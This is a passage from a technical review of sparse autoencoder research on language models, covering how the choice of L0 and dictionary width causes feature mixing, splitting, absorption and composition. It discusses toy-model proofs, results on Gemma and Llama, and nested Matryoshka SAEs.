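The simplest case has two perpendicular features, $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, each with strength 1 when present, and an SAE that can fire only one latent per input. Suppose $\mathbf{f}_1$ appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. A latent along $\mathbf{f}_1$ reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses $\mathbf{f}_2$ in the second, so its average squared error is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. A latent along $0.6\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{f}_2$, scaled to length 1, has an error of 0.308 on the first group and 0.077 on the second. Its average error is 0.154, less than half that of the correct latent.

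In this example $\mathbf{f}_2$ never appears without $\mathbf{f}_1$, so $\mathbf{f}_1$ is the parent and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child. The calculation keeps the second latent fixed along $\mathbf{f}_2$. If that latent could also change direction, the two latents could reduce the error to zero by pointing along $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. The same incentive can stop a latent for "punctuation mark" from firing on commas.

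Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with $K$ active latents. They tilt the latent for feature $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ by adding $\varepsilon$ times the direction of feature $j$ and rescaling to length 1.

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. On these inputs, the tilted latent recovers a little of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs the tilt either changes nothing or adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, the slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is

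$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] \;<\; 0$$

A small tilt therefore always lowers the loss. The correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts.

The proof requires only that some inputs have more than $K$ active features. Under plain TopK, this is true even when $K$ equals the average number of active features, because that number varies between inputs. BatchTopK reduces the problem by letting the number of active latents vary too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately. They expect their BatchTopK results to apply to it, but their theorem suggests that TopK should do worse.

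The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiments. Its slope favours a positive tilt whatever the correlation, but the trained SAEs showed negative mixing for anti-correlated features and none for uncorrelated ones. This is probably because the SAE in the proof has no offsets. A trained decoder offset can supply the average contribution of the dropped features. Tilting a latent then helps only with the part of that contribution that rises or falls with the latent's own firing, which depends on the correlation.

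### The case against sparsity–reconstruction plots

The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents learned every feature exactly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions, limited it to the same L0 of 5 as the trained SAE, and ran both on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. With the SAE's L0 set to 4, the mixed dictionary had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct one.

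In the 50-feature model, the trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11. A companion post, *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, shows that at an L0 of 1, the trained latents have almost no relation to the true features but still reconstruct better than the correct latents. A training method that perfectly recovered a language model's features could therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot of error against sparsity.

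This objection applies when L0 is below its true value. Nobody knows the true value for a language model, so the plot alone can't show whether a comparison was made below it.

*SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows a similar mismatch on a larger scale. It tested five SAE designs, including Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Strengthening the correlations between features also raised the variance explained but made latents slightly worse at detecting their features.

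Because a low L0 damages common features, and a parent feature is active at least as often as any of its children, a low L0 should harm broad concepts more than narrow ones. This is only inferred from how often features fire, since the 50-feature model has no parent and child features.

### Too many active latents

At an L0 of 18, the SAE in the 50-feature model also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. These mixtures have a different cause, which is that many dictionaries can reconstruct the input equally well when more latents can fire than there are features present. For example, two latents on either side of a feature's direction can add up to that direction, so the loss does not favor a single latent that points along it.

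In the 20-feature model, an L0 of 6 distorted the latents slightly and an L0 of 8 ruined most of them. A high L0 did more damage to the rare features, and a low L0 to the common ones.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* proposes training on the sum of two reconstruction losses, one at low L0 and one at high L0. With enough weight on one, the SAE recovered all 20 features. The low-L0 loss appears to rule out the arbitrary solutions, while the high-L0 loss appears to remove the incentive to mix features. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK loss has the same form.

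Lowering L0 during training also seems safer than raising it, because later training corrects the mistakes from too high an L0 more easily than those from too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model while moving L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then held it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because the mixtures it learned early were a local minimum.

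### Detecting mixtures without knowing the features

In a language model researchers can't compare latents with the true features, but they can compare latents with one another. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i},\, \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},j})\big|$$

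Here $h$ is the number of latents, and the sum covers every pair. Suppose each latent combines its own feature with a share $\gamma_i$ of a common feature $\mathbf{g}$, so that its direction is $\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,\mathbf{f}_i + \gamma_i \mathbf{g}$. If the features are perpendicular, the cosine between latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The measure is then zero for a correct dictionary and rises above zero when two latents share a component. It uses absolute values, so negative components also count.

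In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the researchers put the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 should therefore be lower for narrower dictionaries. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained some of the remaining features, because a narrow width also causes mixing.

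A latent that merges two features found in no other latent, such as "red" and "triangle", doesn't raise $c_{\text{dec}}$. A faithful dictionary could also have a fairly high $c_{\text{dec}}$ if the language model gives related concepts similar directions.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, on 500 million tokens each and with three random seeds per L0. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents predict a known concept.

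The Llama curve had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. The Gemma curve was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. As L0 decreased, both curves began to rise steeply near an L0 of 200, where probing scores also peaked.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with one billion training tokens, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Probing scores at this layer differed by less than 0.1 across the whole range of L0, so a poor choice of L0 lowers them but doesn't make the latents useless for probing.

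Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared these results with the SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. Most had an L0 below 100, while the paper estimates that a suitable L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250. If the estimate is right, many published latents mix correlated features because their SAEs are too sparse.

### When one cut-off doesn't suit every latent

The researchers also measured how strongly training activations project onto the decoder directions at layer 12. A faithful latent should have projections close to zero on most inputs, while one that mixes features should have positive or negative projections on many. The distributions were wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750, the center was even narrower than at 200, but a separate hump of large positive projections appeared.

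Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features. A BatchTopK SAE uses a single threshold for all its latents, and there is no reason to expect it to suit every one. The same L0 can be too low for some latents, which miss cases of their concept, and too high for others, which fire where their concept is absent.

JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why it lost much less probing performance than BatchTopK at high L0. As L0 increased, the JumpReLU thresholds rose on average and spread further apart. The researchers used a training method from Anthropic that passes gradients through the threshold to the rest of the SAE, so the encoder and the thresholds can adjust to each other, whereas BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient.

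In the 50-feature model, a wide range of JumpReLU penalty coefficients produced an L0 close to the correct 11. It probably helped that each feature in this model has a strength close to 1 whenever it is present, so any threshold in the gap between 0 and 1 gives the same count. Language-model features with many weak activations would leave no such gap, so the count would depend more on the coefficient.

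Adapting the number of active latents to each input doesn't determine the overall sparsity level either. *SoftSAE* penalizes an average predicted count above a budget $k$, which the researcher still chooses.

### How firm is the estimate of 200?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. The flat part of the Gemma curve doesn't show a precise optimum, and the agreement with probing weakens at high L0. They suggest using it alongside probing where labelled tasks exist, though it is most useful where no such tasks are available, for example in models of biological or chemical data. Their tests cover a few layers of two small language models, and their theory assumes that features are linear directions.

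Probing is also an imperfect check, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that random directions can match trained SAEs on it. The probing peak and the bend in $c_{\text{dec}}$ fall at the same L0, which is better evidence than probing alone because the two measurements have little in common.

Finding the right L0 currently requires training a series of SAEs. The researchers also tried to find it in a single training run by starting with a high L0, adjusting it every 100 steps according to how $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds, and adding a slight downward push to cross the flat region. This worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where the effect of changing L0 appears late and overshooting is easy.

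Setting L0 well is not enough to recover the features when the dictionary is too narrow. *SynthSAEBench*, a harder follow-up by the same two researchers and so not an independent replication, tested SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34. No SAE came close to perfect at any L0 from 15 to 45. Raising L0 improved recall, the share of a feature's occurrences that a latent catches, but reduced precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct. The best design scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines the two, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on labelled activations. The researchers chose an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs, which fits the earlier finding that narrow dictionaries need a lower L0.

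Major public SAEs still use L0s below the estimate of about 200. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with target L0s of 10, 50, 100 and 150. The model card for one of these collections, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends the "medium" setting of 30 to 60 for most tasks. The estimate of about 200 comes from other models, so it doesn't directly show that these settings are too low. Balagansky and colleagues trained a HierarchicalTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, averaging its loss over every cap from 1 to 128. If the right L0 for that dictionary is also near 200, all of those caps are too small.

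### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a different way to choose both L0 and width, based on the principle of minimum description length. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, they pick the one whose codes take the fewest bits to transmit. They call the chosen models MDL-SAEs.

Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender lists the active latents and their strengths. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length is at most about

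$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Lowering L0 shortens the list of active latents, but keeping the same error usually takes a wider dictionary, which lengthens the description of each entry. The total description therefore tends to be shortest at an intermediate L0.

For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents ($D$) and 7 bits per strength ($B$), the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. At the dense extreme, sending the model's 768 activation values directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, the dictionary has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one fires at a time. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this case, but the paper reports 13,993 because it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also explains only 93% of the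 variance, whereas both extremes are exact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and L0s on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing the shortest description therefore selected an intermediate level of detail here without anyone specifying it.

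The rule can also decide whether two concepts deserve an additional latent for their combination. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. The SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because only one latent fires when A and B occur together. The description lengths follow from the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to say whether it fires:

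| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours the combined latent in both cases, while description length favours it only when the concepts are strongly correlated.

L0 and description length can also favor different dictionaries when one concept is the parent of another, as "animal" is of "bird". A flat dictionary can use one latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. A tree-shaped code first encodes whether "animal" is active, and encodes whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is. The tree has a higher L0 because both latents fire on birds, but its description is always shorter. Description length can therefore favor a dictionary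 that keeps a broad concept whole, which L0 never does.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the rule can't be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training enough SAEs for the comparison can take a lot of compute.

The rule also depends on how much error the researcher accepts. Suppose the limit is 2.73 in the 50-feature toy model. The mixed dictionary meets it with five active latents, while the correct one has an error of 4.88 with five and needs more active latents to reach 2.73. Both dictionaries have 50 latents, so the formula gives the mixed one the shorter description. A strict enough limit would exclude the mixed dictionary, but the researcher would then have to know how much error a faithful dictionary should leave.

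## Why do broad features split or develop gaps as the dictionary grows?

A wider dictionary has room for narrow concepts that a small one leaves out. When it adds them, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones or loses some of its cases to them through absorption. A wide dictionary may also merge independent concepts into one latent (feature composition). All three reduce the number of active latents, and the extra width provides the latents needed to do this.

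### One base64 latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting after training dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

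Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding the strings. The model can also use the distinction between letters and digits to predict the next token. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent does.

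Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". An even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The splits don't form a clean tree, because latents can also merge as the dictionary grows.

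Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary would summarize this set by covering each cluster with a single broader latent. If so, choosing the right width matters less than it seems. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned about width, because the language model may itself use a broad feature, such as "punctuation mark", that the wide dictionary no longer contains.

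The two accounts differ over whether the model has the broad feature at all, but both predict narrow latents in a wide dictionary. The base64 latents affect the next token differently, which shows that the model makes the finer distinction but doesn't rule out a broad base64 feature alongside the narrow ones.

### How a gap opens

Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs of increasing width on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a similar latent, but it does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name has its own latent that fires instead. This kind of absorption is harder to notice than a complete split because the broad latent still looks right on most of the examples a researcher would inspect.

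*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption by the sets of inputs on which latents fire. In splitting, the narrow latents together fire on approximately the same inputs as the broad latent did, with almost no overlap among them. In absorption, the broad latent still exists but fails to fire on some of the inputs that belong to a child concept.

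A calculation with two features shows why training favours the gap. Suppose the parent $\mathbf{f}_p$ is present on 25% of tokens and the child $\mathbf{f}_c$ on 5%, only ever alongside the parent. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. A faithful dictionary has one latent along each direction. In the absorbed dictionary, the child's latent points along $\mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c$ and the parent's latent does not activate when the child is present.

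| Features present | Share of tokens | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | parent latent | parent latent |
| Parent and child | 5% | both latents | child latent |
| Neither | 75% | none | none |
| Average active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so a sparsity penalty decides between them, and the absorbed one is cheaper.

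Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE with an L1 penalty can move from the faithful solution to the absorbed one without ever raising its loss. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent's encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_p - \delta\mathbf{f}_c$ and the child's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_c + \delta\mathbf{f}_p$. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, which gives

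$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_p + (\mathbf{f}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_p) = \mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the average sum of activations, $0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta)$, falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, the child's latent has to fire more strongly, and the sum still falls steadily, but only to about 0.27.

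Chanin and colleagues checked the argument by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, the first two of which had the frequencies given in the table. When all the features fired independently, the SAE learned each of them correctly. When the second feature could fire only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still learned the other two correctly.

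The gain in sparsity from absorbing a child equals the child's frequency, but the child must have its own latent. An SAE without a latent for "Lily" has nothing that could fire in place of the latent for female words. As the dictionary grows, more children get latents, and each can take over its own cases from the broad latent. On this account, absorption is a partial split, which becomes complete when the narrow latents cover every case and the broad one has nothing left to fire on.

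### Weaker forms, and SAEs without a penalty

Real features vary in strength, and a latent that combines two of them can't change the strength of one without changing the other. In a second toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone at full strength, but only at 0.22 when the child was also present, adding the small amount of the parent's direction that the child's latent had left out. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent's latent stopped firing. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, though the parent's latent then fired at 0.67 alongside the child.

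TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption can make room for another one. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 on 12 features. One feature fired on 40% of inputs, its child fired on 60% of those, and the other ten each fired on 15% of all inputs. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. At these rates, an average of 2.14 features are active per input, which exceeds the L0 of 2. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90.

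With an L0 of 2.14 or more, the faithful dictionary could also reconstruct everything and the loss would not favor either dictionary, so this experiment doesn't show that absorption occurs when the budget is large enough. In a language model, the budget is probably always too small for full reconstruction. SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, so one more active latent would nearly always reduce the error.

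### Red triangles

Composition affects concepts that have no parent or child. Suppose every input shows one coloured shape. A faithful dictionary uses one latent for "red" and another for "triangle", while a dictionary with a latent for "red triangle" uses only that one. The combined latent also incurs a lower L1 penalty, because with decoder directions of length 1 it fires at about 1.41, while the activations of the separate latents total 2.

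Combinations of concepts take up more of the dictionary than the concepts do separately. Three shapes and five colours need 8 latents if each concept has its own, but 15 if each shape-colour pair does. A narrow dictionary may therefore lack room for pairs that would fit in a wide one.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea by training a small network to store two sets of two features in two dimensions, then training SAEs on its activations. The SAEs mostly learned pairs of features instead of the individual ones, across a hundredfold range of learning rates and sparsity penalties. Adding a penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help them learn the individual features.

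The first version of the experiment is weak evidence because the two features in a pair always had equal strength, so the data contained only four directions, one for each pair. One of the researchers conceded in a comment on the post that the dataset's true features were not the intended ones. In the most useful version, 75% of inputs contained a single feature and the rest contained a pair. The SAEs then found the single features more often, but not reliably. Anders and colleagues expect composition to fade when there are many possible pairs and each is rare, unless two particular features nearly always occur together.

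### The first-letter experiment

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need a broad concept whose correct cases they can list. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which can be checked from the spelling of any token. Each word starting with S is then a possible child of the broader concept "starts with S". Given a few examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma-2-2B also predicts the first letter of a new word with high accuracy.

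The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word's token, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and compared the two as classifiers. They did this for every Gemma Scope SAE that had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on the vectors passed between layers. To check for absorption in other designs, they trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained TopK SAEs on Llama.

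Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but no SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. They caught more of these words at higher L0 but also fired on words with other first letters. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, well below the estimate of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later made for the same model. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating the peak values as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters and was lowest for rare ones such as Z.

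In an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but misses some, including "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

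The researchers confirmed that the model uses that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the wrong letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe before zeroing the latent, the effect vanished.

Some concepts split without being absorbed. In an SAE on layer 0, one latent fires on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with capital "L". A researcher can easily describe and recombine these two, and may prefer them to a single latent. By contrast, no one could guess the gap at "short" from the latent's other examples.

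### Scoring absorption

The absorption rate has to count the unpredictable gaps without counting clean splits. Chanin and colleagues compute it for each letter as follows:

1. Train classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. If an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a clean split. This gives a set of main latents for the letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
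3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's answer for those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity to the probe exceeds 0.025.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by manual inspection, but they say that a broad range of values would work as well. In a typical case, such as "short", the absorbing latent has an effect above 6 and all the others are below 0.5.

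The score probably underestimates the problem because it leaves out tokens where the main latent fires weakly and tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction. The score also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter to the position where it will write the answer. After that, changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

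Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the L1 and TopK ones. The average absorption rate rose with width and sparsity and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The rate varied widely between letters, even within a single SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues report that a wide BatchTopK SAE (65,536 latents, L0 of 40) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had an absorption rate of 0.49 and divided each letter among three latents on average. They used a modified test from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), designed to work at any layer. Because this test also counts partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents, the 0.49 rate isn't directly comparable with scores from the original test.

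### Why tuning doesn't cure it

Since absorption rises with width and sparsity, a narrower or less sparse SAE should have less of it, but both changes cause other problems. At a higher L0, first-letter latents catch more of the words they should but also fire on wrong ones. A narrower dictionary has fewer child latents to absorb the parent feature, but this leaves some child features without latents, and too little width causes a separate kind of mixing called hedging. All of the hundreds of SAEs in the study showed some absorption.

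In the two-feature calculation, the absorbed code has the lower loss at any positive L1 penalty, so lowering the penalty weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. Bussmann and colleagues instead change the training objective by using nested dictionaries.

Absorption also limits what researchers can do with a latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model would name by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the one for another. On layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs changed the answer substantially on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. SAEs with about 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000. A monitor that relied on one latent to detect deception could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate the latent would not reveal them.

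Most of this evidence concerns spelling, where a broad concept has thousands of very specific subconcepts. Absorption also occurs with female names in the children's stories, but that example doesn't show how common it is for other concepts.

### When a family shares one direction

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) derives the sparsity penalty at which "absorption" becomes the code with the lower loss. The paper uses the word in a different sense, to mean that a family of concepts such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapses into one direction for "fruit".

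In their model, every child has a direction $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is common to the family and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is specific to the child. The number $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. If $k$ children are active together, the activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = k\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{r}_i$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs this exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. An SAE with only the family latent uses one latent but misses everything specific to the children, so its cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The family latent is cheaper when

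$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.33 for four. With one active child, there is no boundary because both codes use one latent and only the child's own latent is exact.

This almost reverses the event that Chanin and colleagues describe:

| | Gaps in a broad latent | Collapse into a family direction |
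|---|---|---|
| What disappears | the broad latent's firing on some cases | the separate latents for the children |
| Effect on reconstruction | none in the ideal case | everything specific to the children is lost |
| Children active at once | one is enough | at least two |

The boundary therefore doesn't predict when "starts with S" will stop firing on "short". It also has little bearing on families of mutually exclusive features, such as punctuation marks, because a token can't be both a comma and a period. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in definitions. They attribute the gaps to the dynamics of L1 training, but Chanin and colleagues also found them in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

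On synthetic data, the boundary predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. That test compares the losses of the same two codes, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases.

The researchers then tested the theory on Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. They had preregistered the prediction that families with a higher boundary would less often share a single strongest latent. The correlation had to be −0.6 or lower to count as a success, but it was +0.41. They attributed much of this to family size, because a single latent is more likely to be the strongest for every member of a small family by chance. They left open whether the theory also fails to transfer to real SAEs.

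They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match its individual children. With family size held constant, this measure's correlation with the estimated boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. When they applied the method to new families without changing it further, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of randomly chosen "siblings" did not reproduce these correlations.

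Using new families guards against overfitting, but the method for finding the shared direction differs between the two layers, and the pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. The estimate also uses family size in place of the number of children active at once. With family size held constant, the estimate varies mostly with how much the children differ, so the correlations show that families with similar members have a better-represented shared direction. This result agrees with the theory, but the analysis compares families within the same SAE, so it doesn't show that a stronger sparsity penalty causes the collapse.

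### A toy SAE that neither recovers nor merges

In another study from September 2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia examined when training recovers the true features and when it merges a child feature with its parent. The setup had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In some pairs, the child could fire only when its parent did. Plascencia varied the share of such pairs, the L1 penalty and the number of latents, and did 20 training runs for each combination.

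Recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A merge was a latent very close to a combination of two features but not to either one alone. Full absorption would count as a merge, because the child's latent then points along the sum of the parent and child features.

Neither outcome occurred in the 200 main runs, which used the specified procedure on ten of the 165 combinations, or in another 3,300 runs, which covered all 165 with a faster standard optimiser. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but in the main runs the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting did not change this result. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but the wider SAEs still matched only 3.6%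 of the features, and some of them also split a feature between two latents.

These results neither support nor refute the usual account of absorption, which describes what happens to latents that already line up with features when one feature implies another. Here the latents failed to line up even when no features were nested. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, about 115 fired on an average input that contained only six features. So many active latents allow many equally good reconstructions, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models when L0 is too high.

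Absorption would also have done little to increase sparsity in this experiment. A nested child fired on only about one input in a thousand, so even with every pair nested, absorbing all 128 children would have cut the average number of active latents per input by about 0.125 out of 4.1. That is a 3% reduction, compared with a sixth in the two-feature example. Nesting a pair also made the child rarer as well as dependent on its parent, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Plascencia proposes a follow-up that keeps the children's frequency the same.

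## How does a nested dictionary keep broad features?

In an ordinary SAE, the latent for female words can stop firing on "Lily" without making the reconstruction worse, because the latent for "Lily" supplies the missing direction. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct each activation using only its first few latents. If these include the latent for female words but not the one for "Lily", failing to fire on "Lily" makes that reconstruction worse.

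Noa Nabeshima developed the design in parallel with Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, and the two versions appeared about a week apart in December 2024 under the same name. Nabeshima worked on a small model trained on children's stories and drew the nested sizes at random, while Bussmann's group used a few fixed sizes and BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B. They then collaborated on the paper that Bussmann and colleagues published at ICML in 2025. The idea comes from Matryoshka representation learning, which trains vectors whose first entries are useful on their own.

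### One dictionary, several reconstructions

A Matryoshka SAE numbers its latents and uses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width. The first $m$ latents form a prefix, and every prefix contains all the smaller ones. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, the reconstruction from a prefix is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

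The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, and the last term is the AuxK loss for dead latents:

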